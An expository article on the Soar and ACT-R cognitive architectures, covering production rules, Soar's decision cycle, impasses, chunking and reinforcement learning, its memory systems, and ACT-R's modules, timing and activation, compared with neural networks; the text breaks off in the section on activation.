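# Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures as an alternative to neural networks for general intelligence

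## What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that supplies the fixed parts of a mind: several memories, the processes that store and retrieve their contents, and a cycle that picks one action after another. Users change only the knowledge in the memories from one task to the next, so the same architecture can run a simulated pilot or a model of a schoolchild doing algebra. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most used. The computer scientist Allen Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R at the same university, out of his earlier theories of human memory.

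Soar in particular was meant to achieve general intelligence. Its designers hoped that a fixed set of mechanisms, given enough knowledge, would produce any intelligent behaviour. Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, instead get their behaviour from numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights to reduce errors or increase rewards, and the networks' builders write in very little knowledge by hand.

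### Rules and the machinery that runs them

Newell compared an architecture to a computer's hardware and the architecture's knowledge to software. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, defines an architecture more exactly as those memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an agent that do not depend on the task. In both Soar and ACT-R, learning can change the contents of the memory systems, but it cannot add a memory system or change how the systems are connected.

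Much of the knowledge takes the form of production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the small store of what the agent is currently perceiving, pursuing and thinking about. Newell and his long-time collaborator Herbert Simon illustrated the idea in 1972 with a thermostat, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reprint. Three of its rules are enough to show how it works:

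- If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
- If the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If the temperature is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

Suppose the room is at 66° and the furnace is off. Working memory holds these two facts. The machinery compares them with the conditions of all three rules. Only the furnace-on rule matches, so its action runs. Working memory now contains "furnace on", so no rule matches on the next pass, and nothing happens until the temperature changes. If the room later overheats to 73°, the furnace-off rule matches and shuts the furnace down. The order of events comes from the rules and the state of the room, rather than from a sequence of steps that someone wrote.

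Newell and Simon's example has one more rule, which calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater when the temperature is below 32°. A programmer can add it without changing the others, which is the main attraction of the format. But at 30° with the furnace off, two rules match at once, and nothing in either one determines which should act. The architecture's fixed machinery has to make that choice, and much of the difference between architectures lies in design decisions of this kind. One of Newell's early rule languages used whichever rule came first in the list. ACT-R weighs a learned estimate of each rule's usefulness, while Soar has a richer scheme in which further rules can mark a candidate action as preferred or rejected.

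### From thinking aloud to one theory of the mind

The formal idea is older than artificial intelligence. Davis and King (1975), in *An Overview of Production Systems*, date it to 1943, when the logician Emil Post used such rules to rewrite strings of symbols. Newell and Simon came to it through studies of human problem solving, as Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) recounts. In the late 1950s they asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit, and charted every step. Their program at the time, the General Problem Solver, used a single method. It found the most important difference between the present situation and the goal, then picked an action to reduce it.

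The charts did not fit that method well. A person who knew that D was 5 immediately concluded that T was 0, since 5 + 5 ends in 0. That step looked more like a separate piece of knowledge, applied as soon as the situation allowed. The program also tended to go ever deeper into one subproblem without regard for the wider situation. So for each step on a chart, Newell wrote down the conditions under which the person had taken it. Together, the conditions and steps formed a list of if-then rules. Before anyone used this format as an engineering tool, there was therefore some evidence that it described how people think, although the evidence came from puzzles with clear rules and a definite answer.

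Newell's larger argument began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), he listed 59 phenomena that experimenters were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people search memory serially or in parallel. He expected thirty more years of the same work to yield about a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, and he did not believe that they would add up to a science of the mind.

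Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by quite different methods. An experimenter who does not know which method a subject used can always reinterpret the result, and one who averages over several methods may find a regularity that holds for none of them. Newell thought that a theorist could work out the method only by knowing the person's goal, the structure of the task, and the fixed structure of the mind. Most theories of the day left out a crucial part of the mind's fixed structure, the part that determines which mental operation comes next. Production systems were the only model of human control he knew of that included it. One of his proposed remedies was a single program that would take in the instructions for many small laboratory tasks and perform them all.

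That proposal grew into his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), Newell argued that cognitive science had found many reliable regularities and developed many "microtheories", each covering a few of them, and that it now had the tools to attempt theories covering the full range. The book's example was Soar, which Newell applied to typing, memory, syllogisms, letter puzzles, sentence comprehension and a task from child development. Because a single mechanism has to serve for all of these, a theorist cannot redesign it for each experiment. Newell presented Soar as one candidate among several that the field ought to build.

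Simon did not follow Newell here, and went on writing programs that simulated people over a significant range of tasks without claiming to model the whole mind. Cooper and Shallice criticized Newell more directly. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), they argued that he had not dealt adequately with the difficulties that beset psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, or with what they called irrelevant specification. This second problem is serious for any architecture. A program must run, so its builders have to settle many details on which psychology has no evidence. When the program then matches human data, it is hard to tell which details produced the match. Cooper and Shallice did not think this ruled out unified theories. Their point seems to be that a good fit is stronger evidence when the parts responsible for it can be identified.

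### What Soar and ACT-R share

ACT-R is designed mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build capable agents, though each is also used to some extent for the other's purpose. Their working memories reflect this difference. ACT-R limits working memory to a fixed set of buffers, through which modules such as vision and long-term memory pass information. An ACT-R model doing a long calculation must therefore repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. Soar does not limit the size of working memory. Laird observes that this makes complex agents easier to build, but also makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage the information they have in mind.

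Underneath, the designs are similar enough that Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a leading ACT-R researcher, published a joint description in 2017. They first named it a standard model of the mind, and it is now the Common Model of Cognition. It draws on Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Rosenbloom's Sigma, and it has these parts:

- working memory, which represents the current situation and the agent's goals and contains a buffer for each of the other modules;
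- procedural memory, the long-term store of skills, usually in the form of production rules;
- declarative memory, the long-term store of facts and experiences, which the agent searches by means of a cue;
- perception, which delivers information about the world to working memory;
- a motor module, which turns commands into movement.

The modules work together in a repeating cycle. In each cycle, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action, which changes working memory. In models of people, selecting and applying one action takes about 50 milliseconds. For example, when someone has just understood the question "What is the capital of France?", one action places a cue in the declarative buffer, in the form of a partial description with the city missing. Declarative memory returns "Paris" to that buffer, and a second action passes the word to the motor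 module as a command to speak. The two actions take about a tenth of a second, on top of the time needed to retrieve the fact and say the word. The Common Model has no separate module for planning or for language, so both must arise from long sequences of these actions and the knowledge that guides them.

The model is deliberately abstract. It specifies functions and connections but not mechanisms, so Soar and ACT-R can both conform to it even though they differ on whether an action consists of one rule or several. The model is also unfinished. The original version covered routine thinking about a task. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add two modules, one for emotion and one for assessing the agent's own state. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues,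 2025) would let an agent reason about its own thinking and give it a memory of past episodes separate from its memory for facts.

In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question the standards of evidence by which the model's proponents judge that the field has converged. Their criticism has some merit, because the three architectures are hardly independent discoveries. Laird and Rosenbloom both worked with Newell, and Sigma came from one of Soar's inventors. The agreement among the architectures is a reason to test the shared design, not proof that it is correct, and researchers have since compared the design with brain scans.

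### How a neural network differs

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes numbers describing an input, multiplies them by weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. It repeats this over many layers to produce an output. Training starts with more or less random weights. For each example, the training procedure measures how wrong the output is, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

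A network that only multiplies its input by a single weight shows how training works. If the weight is 0.5, the input 2 and the correct output 3, the network produces 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −8, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.4 to 0.9. The output is then 1.8 and the squared error is 1.44. Training a language model uses the same procedure with billions of weights and an enormous quantity of text. The model is first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word, and the text supplies the right answer. Later training typically adjusts the weights to raise a reward, for instance for solving a problem correctly.

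A neural network could also be trained to run the thermostat, using thousands of examples of temperatures and furnace states, each with the correct response. It would probably learn to behave just as the rules do, but the number 70 would not appear anywhere in it, because the threshold would depend on many weights together. Lowering the threshold to 68 would ordinarily require preparing new examples and training the network again, whereas in the rule system it only requires editing the rules that mention 70. The rule system is also much easier to inspect, because a person can read each piece of knowledge separately.

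Language models have the advantage when it comes to acquiring knowledge. A working knowledge of kitchens or of English is harder to write down than two thresholds. Newell's group ran into this problem early. In the mid-1970s they set out to build very large production systems, and soon concluded that the only way was to have the system learn everything from instruction, with no one writing individual rules. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, none of the resulting programs could take general instructions and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell described the project as "a first-class failure", though it produced much of the technology that later went into Soar. Sumers and colleagues say that architectures lost popularity in artificial intelligence because they need many rules specified in advance and work only in domains that someone can describe in logical terms. A language model avoids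 both problems by learning from ordinary text.

Soar and ACT-R both attach learned numbers to their symbols. Each fact in declarative memory has an activation, which estimates from past use how likely the fact is to be needed now. Rules can have a utility, which rises or falls with the rewards that follow their use. Both architectures update utilities by a form of temporal-difference learning, which researchers also use to train neural networks. An agent's rules cannot read or directly alter any of these numbers, so the agent cannot reason about part of what it has learned. The difference from neural networks is therefore one of degree, but it is large. A Soar agent without these numbers would still have its rules and facts, even if it chose among them badly, while a network's knowledge is all in its weights.

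### Two separate claims

People claim both that cognitive architectures resemble the human mind and that they can produce general intelligence, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program in 1958 to simulate human players, but it never played especially well. Other groups were writing chess programs with no interest in how people think. A model can match human reaction times on a memory test to within a few milliseconds and still be useless for working in an unfamiliar kitchen. An agent can also be very capable without working anything like a person.

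The proponents of the Common Model intend it to describe both people and artificial systems of similar general ability, but most of the evidence bears on only one of these claims. Brain imaging and experiments on human speed and error can show whether the architecture's fixed design resembles the human mind's. Systems in daily use show that an architecture can do a particular job, often after experts have spent a long time supplying the knowledge. General ability requires a harder test, in which the agent faces an open-ended task, whose goals, concepts and steps were not specified when the agent was built, and must acquire the missing knowledge itself.

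## How Soar decides and learns

Soar's design starts from the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of choosing and applying operators. An operator is an action, either internal, such as adding two numbers or retrieving a fact, or external, such as moving a robot's arm. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes version 9.6. The *Introduction* to the current manual gives the version as 9.6.5. The basic design is the same, but the manual makes more cautious claims about some of the learning.

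Solving a small problem with toy blocks uses most of these mechanisms. In *Using Diverse Cognitive Mechanisms for Action Modeling*, Laird, Xu and Wintermute gave a Soar agent three blocks. A and B were on the table, and C was on A. The agent had to build a tower with A on B, B on C and C on the table. The right first move was to put C on the table, but the agent had no rule that favoured it over the other legal moves.

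### The decision cycle

Each cycle begins with input, when new information from perception and the long-term memories arrives in working memory. In the tower example, this information includes the facts that C is on A and A and B are on the table.

In the elaboration phase that follows, all rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. Soar's operators compete with each other, rather than its rules as in the thermostat, and each rule contributes one piece of knowledge about the operators.

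The rules usually fire in waves. Some fill in the description of the situation, for example by marking B and C as clear because nothing is on top of them. Others then propose operators. A single rule that proposes moving any clear block to any other free place matches in three ways here, so it fires three times, proposing to move B onto C, C onto B, and C onto the table. A last wave evaluates the proposals by attaching preferences to them. The phase ends when no new rule matches.

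What these rules add lasts only while their conditions hold. If someone puts a cup on top of B, then B is no longer clear, and both proposals that involve B disappear without any rule deleting them.

A fixed procedure now selects one operator from the preferences. Rules can declare an operator required, prohibited, rejected, best, worst, or better or worse than another. They can also declare it indifferent, meaning as good as the alternatives. The Soar manual gives the order in which the procedure applies these preferences. It selects a required operator immediately. Otherwise it removes prohibited and rejected operators, then any operator that is worse than another candidate. If any remaining operators are marked "best", it keeps only those. It then drops any marked "worst", as long as others remain. If several operators are left and all are indifferent, it picks one, either at random or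 with a bias from learned numbers. Because the procedure compares operators with each other before it considers "best" preferences, an operator that is better than a "best" one beats it. The developers intended this, so that knowledge of how two particular operators compare outweighs a general judgement about one of them.

Once Soar has selected an operator, further rules apply it by changing working memory or writing a motor command, which the output phase sends on. Unlike proposals, these changes stay in place after the rules stop matching. This is necessary because an action often makes its own preconditions false. For example, the robot can put A on B only if B is clear, and B is no longer clear once A is on it.

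Then the next cycle starts with fresh input. According to the Soar project's website, the primary principle of the design is that every decision combines the knowledge relevant at that moment, and that Soar never compiles decisions into a sequence it cannot interrupt. If the reasons for the current operator disappear while Soar is applying it, Soar drops the operator immediately.

### When the rules do not settle the next step

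Soar reaches an impasse when the selection procedure cannot choose an operator, or when no rule can carry out the one it chose. It responds by opening a substate, a new workspace linked to the original state. Inside the substate, the agent proposes, selects and applies operators as before, but to resolve the impasse. It can read everything in the states above, but it can sense and act on the world only through the top state. If it reaches another impasse in the substate, Soar opens another substate below it.

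Laird distinguishes three kinds of impasse:

- No rule proposes an operator. Suppose the blocks form a single stack in the wrong order, and the agent has rules for putting one block on another but none for unstacking. The only clear block has nowhere to go. In the substate, the agent might search its memory for another kind of move or ask a person for advice. The impasse ends when this produces a new proposal in the original state.
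- Rules propose several operators, but the preferences do not single one out or contradict each other. The agent has to create further preferences, for instance by working out where each move would lead.
- The agent has selected an operator, but no rule applies it. It then carries the operator out in smaller steps. In Soar's *Blocks World (Hierarchical)*, a sample agent, moving a block breaks down into picking it up and putting it down, and each of these breaks down into movements of a gripper. The same impasse occurs when an action simply takes time in the outside world, and in that case the agent usually just waits.

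The Soar manual classifies impasses a little differently. Its overview lists three kinds, but its detailed account lists four. A "no-change" impasse occurs when no operator is proposed or when no rule can apply the selected operator. Ties and conflicts are separate kinds. The fourth is a "constraint failure", in which rules require two different operators or both require and prohibit the same one. Adding preferences cannot resolve a constraint failure, so the agent has to remove the reasons for the contradictory preferences.

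Events can also make an impasse irrelevant. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding whether to move block A or block B when a child throws A out of a window. Only one option remains, so Soar discards the substate and learns nothing from it.

### Looking ahead

The tower problem produces a tie because rules propose three moves without attaching a preference to any of them. A programmer could avoid the impasse by declaring all the moves indifferent. The manual's blocks program does this, then moves blocks at random until it happens to finish the tower. *Part V* of the Soar tutorial, which covers planning, recommends using this preference only for moves that are equally good. If the agent lacks information about which move is best, the programmer should leave the preference out, because the resulting tie triggers planning.

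The agent of Laird and colleagues resolved the tie as follows:

1. Soar opened a substate that listed the three tied moves. General-purpose rules proposed an "evaluate" operator for each.
2. The agent selected the operator for evaluating "C to the table". It had no rule that gave this move a value, so a second impasse occurred and Soar opened a second substate.
3. In the second substate, rules copied the positions of the blocks and applied the move to the copy. The copy now had all three blocks on the table.
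4. Another rule scored the copy by counting the blocks that were where the goal required them. C was, so the score was 1.
5. The score went back to the first substate, and the second one disappeared. The agent then evaluated the other two moves in the same way.
6. With all the scores in, rules turned them into preferences. "C to the table" won, the tie was over, and the agent made the move.

A block must count as placed only if everything under it is also in place. Otherwise, moving B onto C would score 1, the same as the right move, even though C is still on top of A and the agent would have to take both off.

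Once C is on the table, the agent has six possible moves, since each block can go onto either of the others. The moves tie again, and the agent uses the same procedure to choose moving B onto C, which scores 2. Putting A onto B then brings the score to 3 and finishes the tower.

Very little of this is specific to blocks. The programmer supplies a model of what each move does and a way to score the outcome. Soar includes the rules that set up the evaluations, copy the state and compare the results, and programmers can use them unchanged on other problems. If a simulated move does not lead to a state that the agent can score, the agent simulates further moves, with more ties and deeper substates. According to Laird, several standard search methods arise this way, including the alpha-beta search that chess programs use. Which method the agent performs depends on what it can tell about the states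 it reaches.

Soar deletes the contents of a substate when the impasse ends, so an agent that relies on look-ahead alone has to repeat the whole evaluation the next time it meets the same tie.

### The rule that chunking writes

Chunking removes this waste by storing the outcome as a new rule. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented it as a general way to learn rules from experience in pursuing goals, and chunking is still Soar's main method for learning skills.

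Soar keeps a record of every rule that fires in a substate. As soon as the substate produces a result, here the preference for moving C to the table, chunking traces back through the record to find which facts the result depended on. The preference came from a rule that compared scores. The score of 1 came from rules that tested the simulated positions and the goal, and the simulated positions came from rules that copied the real positions and then moved C. The tracing stops at the real positions, the goal and the proposed moves, because they all existed before the substate opened.

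Those older facts become the conditions of the learned rule, and the result becomes its action. The scores and the simulated positions drop out, because they existed only inside the substate. No rule tested the colour of the blocks or the time of day, so the learned rule does not mention them either. In words, it comes out roughly like this:

> If the goal is a tower of three blocks, the blocks that belong at the top and in the middle are on the table, the block that belongs at the bottom is on top of the one that belongs at the top, and a proposed move would put the bottom block on the table, then prefer that move.

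The rule does not name A, B or C, because chunking replaces particular objects with variables wherever the original reasoning allows it. The rule would also work for blocks D, E and F, provided the agent's original rules did not refer to the blocks by name. Its exact conditions depend on how the programmer wrote the rules for simulating and scoring moves. Chunking also creates separate rules that give the score of each simulated move directly.

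When the agent next meets this arrangement of blocks, rules propose the same three moves. The learned rule now matches too and adds its preference during the same elaboration phase. The selection procedure finds a single best move, so no impasse occurs and the agent moves C without simulating anything. When Laird and colleagues ran the identical problem four times in a row, an agent with a hand-written model of the moves learned enough rules in the first run that it no longer needed the model. If C had started on B, the rule above would not have matched, and the agent would have looked ahead again and learned another rule.

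Soar learns different kinds of rules from different impasses. When operators tie, it learns rules that evaluate them, and when no operator is proposed, it learns rules that propose one. In the agent with the gripper, chunking compiles the small steps of picking up a block into rules that issue the gripper commands directly from the top state.

Learned rules have become much more general. Earlier versions of chunking turned only Soar's internal labels for objects into variables and left every other value unchanged. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on the subject, compares what the same arithmetic agent learns in two versions. In Soar 9.4 it learned 1,263 rules, including one for borrowing in subtraction that applied only to taking 7 from 0 when the next two digits to the left were 0 and 5. In Soar 9.6 it learns 8 rules, and the corresponding one covers any column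 where the lower digit is larger than the upper one and the next column has only a 0 to borrow from. The new method achieves this by recording why each fact matched, including comparisons such as "smaller than", as well as which fact it was.

### Where chunking fails

A learned rule is correct only if it always gives the result the substate would have given, so chunking requires deterministic reasoning in the substate. If Soar picked one of the contributing operators at random or using learned numbers, the same reasoning could have ended differently another time, and Soar does not keep the rule. Laird planned to relax this restriction so that Soar would add such a rule once it had enough experience to be confident in it. The manual for Soar 9.6.5 still describes the restriction.

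The restriction rules out a lot, because people often have to reason from estimates and guesses. An agent that does so in a substate may have to repeat the reasoning every time.

Deterministic reasoning can still lead to bad rules. The Soar tutorial gives an example from the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. At one point two of each are on the right bank with the boat. The agent simulates sending one missionary across alone, finds that this leaves one missionary with two cannibals, and learns to reject the move. But the learned rule rejects any move that takes one missionary across, even with a cannibal. Taking one of each is on the path to the solution, so the agent can get stuck.

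The program's original rules caused the problem. They handled each kind of passenger separately, so they never tested whether a cannibal was also in the boat, and chunking had no such test to copy. Adding the test to the original rules fixed the problem. A programmer who had not turned on learning would probably never have noticed anything wrong with the rules.

In the same puzzle, the developers tried scoring each state by the number of people who had already reached the desired bank. This made the agent much faster when chunking was off, but slower when it was on. The score is a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, and chunking turned the wrong judgements into lasting rules along with the right ones. The tutorial concludes that "chunking is only as good as the problem solving".

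Laird describes the new version of chunking as ensuring that rules are correct and as general as possible without being over-general, but the Soar manual lists several known ways in which incorrect rules can still arise. For example, the reasoning may depend on the absence of some fact from the substate, and chunking has no practical way to express why the fact was absent. The developers have so far provided only one optional filter against such problems, and switching it on stops some agents from learning any rules at all. Chunking is automatic, as Laird says, in that the agent does not have to decide to learn, but it is off by default and a programmer has to turn it on.

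### Learning from reward

For many years chunking was Soar's only learning mechanism, and production rules were its only long-term memory. The developers wanted as few mechanisms as possible. According to the manual, they gave up this goal after applying Soar to varied tasks in complex environments and finding the two insufficient.

One addition was reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow them. A rule can attach a number to a proposed operator. The number is an estimate of future reward, and if several such rules match the same operator, Soar adds their numbers together. The sum is the operator's value in that situation, for which the usual symbol is *Q*. After each choice, Soar corrects the estimate. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the manual, gives the size of the correction as

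*δ* = *α* × [*r* + *γ* × *Q*(next) − *Q*(current)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *Q*(current) is the value of the operator it chose, and *Q*(next) is the value of the operator it chooses next. The learning rate *α* sets how large each correction is, and the discount rate *γ* makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in brackets is the difference between what the agent now expects, given what happened, and what it expected before. Soar divides *δ* equally among the rules that contributed to the current value.

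The manual's worked example roughly fits the tower. Suppose two rules match the proposal to move C to the table, one with the number 2.3 and the other with −1, so the move's value is 1.3. The agent makes the move, receives a reward of 1.0, and next chooses an operator whose value is 0.5. With Soar's defaults of *α* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.9, the correction is 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.45 − 1.3) = 0.045. Each rule gets half of it, so the numbers become 2.3225 and −0.9775. A programmer can also choose a variant called Q-learning, in which *Q*(next) is the highest value among the operators proposed next, even if the agent chooses a different one.

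Mathematically, this is a neural network with a single layer. Each rule is an input that equals 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it does not, and the rule's number is the weight. But reinforcement learning in Soar only adjusts the weights. Unlike a network with many layers, it does not discover new features of the situation, so the rules that test for them have to come from elsewhere. A programmer can write the rules by hand, but this soon becomes impractical, since a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with four possible moves from each needs four million of them. A programmer can instead write a template from which Soar generates rules for the situations the agent actually meets, though matching templates can come to require a lot of computation in long runs. Chunking can also supply rules, with starting values that come from look-ahead and that later rewards refine.

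Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't settle the choice. Laird considers this an advantage for safety. A programmer can write an ordinary rule that always rejects moves leading to a collision, and the robot then learns by trial and error only among the remaining moves. The programmer also writes the rules that set the reward, because Soar has no built-in source of reward.

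### Memories for facts and experiences

Laird illustrates the other memories with an exercise in which a person imagines the word "WOW", turns it upside down to read "MOM", and then says when they last saw that person's sister. In a Soar agent that James Boggs built for this task, a spatial-visual system holds and rotates the image, semantic memory identifies the sister, and episodic memory supplies the most recent meeting. Rules interpret the instructions and pass the information along.

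Rules can directly test any fact in working memory, but they have to be matched against it in every cycle, and this takes significantly longer as working memory grows. A large long-term memory slows an agent much less. According to Laird, Soar agents have held millions and even tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes and still responded in real time, which requires a decision about every 50 milliseconds. An agent therefore has to keep its knowledge in long-term memory and retrieve only a small part of it into working memory at any moment, which makes the choice of what to retrieve important.

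To retrieve a fact from semantic memory, a rule creates a cue, such as "a room with a trash can in it". Soar finds the item that fits best and copies the whole item into a buffer. If several items fit, Soar compares their activation, a measure adopted from ACT-R. Recent and frequent use raises an item's activation, and so do links to whatever is in working memory. For example, the word "bank" will normally bring up a financial institution if the agent has just been dealing with one, but an agent canoeing down a river is more likely to retrieve the river bank.

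Programmers can fill semantic memory from existing databases such as WordNet, which contains English words and their meanings. The agent can also add facts as it runs, but Soar does not store them automatically. A rule must first propose an operator that stores the fact.

Soar, by contrast, fills episodic memory automatically. At the end of every decision, it stores a snapshot of the top state, which contains what the agent is perceiving and doing. To save space, it records only what has changed since the last snapshot. To retrieve an episode, the agent provides a partial description of a whole situation, and Soar returns the best match, with a preference for recent episodes. The agent can then step forwards or backwards to replay what happened. Finding recent episodes takes constant time, but finding old ones gradually takes longer as the memory grows.

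Both memories can help with the tower. In the look-ahead described earlier, rules simulated the effect of each move, but Laird and colleagues also tried agents without such rules. One had two instructions in semantic memory, which were to delete the fact that the block is on its old support and to add the fact that it is on the new one. The agent followed them step by step on its internal copy of the blocks. After one run, chunking had turned this process into rules.

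Another agent predicted the effects of its moves from experience. It searched episodic memory for a time when it had made the same move in a similar situation, stepped forward to the point where the move was complete, and applied the same change to its copy. At first it had no relevant episodes and moved blocks at random. Over four runs of the same problem, its number of moves fell to the minimum, which an agent with hand-written rules achieved from the start. With chunking on, internal reasoning also fell, because learned rules replaced the retrievals and eventually chose the moves directly. Because the runs repeated one tiny problem, they are stronger evidence that the mechanisms work together than that the learning carries over to new problems. The agent also depended on hand-written, general-purpose rules to turn memories into predictions. Laird lists learning to predict the effects of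 one's own actions among the abilities missing from the architecture itself.

Chunking over retrieved memories is risky because the memory may change after Soar has learned the rule. The rule also contains no record of why Soar retrieved that memory rather than another. And if the agent retrieves a fact directly into a substate, chunking treats the fact as local and leaves it out of the conditions, so the rule can be too general. According to the Soar manual, an agent that learns from instruction can exploit this last effect. A rule that required the instructions to be in working memory would be useless, since the agent would need the same instructions again every time. If the agent instead stores the instructions and then recalls them inside a substate, the learned rule works without them. To keep such a rule from becoming too general, the programmer must make sure the agent also checks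 the instructions against the actual situation. Rosie, which learns tasks from a human teacher, is the best-known Soar agent of this type.

### Images and space

Symbols such as "C is on A" leave out most of what a camera captures, including distances, angles and shapes. Soar's spatial-visual system keeps this information in a separate store between perception and working memory. For robots, the store holds a three-dimensional model of the objects in view, and for video games it can hold two-dimensional images. The agent chooses what to extract by setting up filters, which automatically place facts such as "this object is to the left of that one" in working memory.

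The agent can also add imaginary objects, move or rotate them, and check whether anything collides. In the tower problem, it can predict the effect of a move without a rule that states what the move does, by picturing the block centred on top of its destination and reading off the new relations. Laird describes a robot that used the same system when its arm hid a red block from the camera. The robot still treated the block as present because its spatial model still contained it.

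Chunking cannot compile this kind of prediction into a rule. The outcome depends on exact positions that are not in working memory, so Soar would not have a complete set of conditions for the rule. An agent that plans with mental images therefore has to picture the move each time, even if it has made the same move many times before.

The spatial-visual system also needs objects to be identified before it receives them. Soar has no general mechanism for learning perceptual categories. An agent can store images and compare positions, and with suitable rules it can learn new facts about blocks, but none of its learning mechanisms would teach it to tell a block from a cup in a camera image. Robot builders have to supply that ability separately.

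## How ACT-R remembers and acts

John Anderson and his colleagues designed ACT-R to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make, so almost every mechanism in it has a duration or a probability of failure. The architecture grew out of a 1973 simulation of human memory, and Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, still consider memory its strongest area. The name stands for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational. "Rational" refers to how Anderson arrived at the memory equations, by asking what an efficient memory ought to do.

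### Modules and buffers

An ACT-R model consists of modules that work in parallel and production rules that coordinate them. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules for vision, hand movements, goals and declarative memory, and simpler ones for hearing and speech. It also links the modules to brain regions, so the design can be tested with brain scans. Current versions also have an imaginal module, which holds the intermediate state of a problem, and a module that estimates short periods of time.

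Each module exchanges information with the rules through a buffer, which holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a unit of declarative memory with named slots. The chunk for 3 + 4 = 7, for example, has slots for the two numbers and their sum. The rules can therefore respond to only one object in the visual field, the one the model is attending to, and only one fact from memory, the one just retrieved. When a rule clears a buffer, ACT-R automatically adds the chunk to declarative memory. If an identical chunk is already there, ACT-R merges the two and counts this as another use of the chunk.

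The goal buffer explains why the same sight can lead to different actions. Someone who sees the numbers 64 and 36 could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. The goal determines which they do. It also keeps track of where they are in a calculation while nothing on the page changes.

Vision in ACT-R works in two steps. To find a red object near the top of a screen, a rule sends those two constraints to the visual module, which returns the location of an object that fits. Another rule then moves attention to that location, and 85 milliseconds later a chunk describing the object appears in a buffer. Like people, ACT-R takes the same time to locate a single green object among blue ones however many blue ones there are. But the module is a theory of attention and explains little about perception. Software outside the model supplies the descriptions of the objects, and according to Ritter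 and colleagues, ACT-R mostly does not learn to recognize new visual symbols. Its users, like Soar's, have to supply the perceptual categories.

### One rule at a time

ACT-R fires one rule in each 50-millisecond cycle. Its modules work in parallel, so a model can search its memory, read a word and move a finger at the same time. But each buffer holds only one chunk, so a model that needs two facts must retrieve them one after the other. And if two tasks both need a rule to fire at the same moment, one has to wait.

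These limits let a modeller add up a response time step by step. *Activation and Context* (2005), a unit of the ACT-R tutorial, includes a model that decides whether it has previously studied the sentence "The lawyer is in the store". A typical run goes as follows:

1. Two rules locate the word "lawyer" and move attention to it, and vision encodes the word. This takes 185 milliseconds.
2. Two more rules fetch the word's meaning and place it in the goal, which brings the total to 285.
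3. Three rules and another 85 milliseconds of vision do the same for "store", bringing the total to 520.
4. A rule requests a studied sentence about a lawyer, and memory returns one 254 milliseconds later. The total is now 824.
5. A rule finds that the retrieved sentence matches the one on the screen and sends a command to press the "yes" key. The key goes down at 1,084 milliseconds.

Nine rules account for 450 of these milliseconds. Only retrieval, which takes 254 milliseconds, depends on the state of the model's memory. If people recognize some studied sentences faster than others, the difference in the model must therefore come from retrieval, because everything else takes the same time for every sentence.

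The limit of one rule at a time also leads to predictions about doing two things at once. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues discuss, people pressed a key to report where something appeared on a screen and spoke to report the pitch of a tone. After practising the tasks separately, they took 279 milliseconds for the first and 445 for the second. When they did both together, they took 283 and 456, so the tasks hardly interfered with each other.

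An ACT-R model reproduces this result despite the theory's bottleneck. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks need their rules at different moments. With enough practice, each task needs only a single rule, and one task can then delay the other by at most 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry later found some interference even after extensive practice. They considered a maximum of 20 to 40 milliseconds more likely than 50, and they argued against a central bottleneck, while other researchers defended it. The timing data are compatible with ACT-R's limit but do not establish it. Anderson and colleagues accept that some well-practised responses may run directly from one module to another, and that ACT-R might have to be extended to include such links.

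### How activation rises and falls

Whether memory returns a fact, and how quickly, depends on the fact's activation. The main part of this number is the base-level activation, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used the fact:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*^−*d*)

Here *t* is the time in seconds since one use, and the sum runs over all uses. The decay rate *d* is usually 0.5, so each use contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age.

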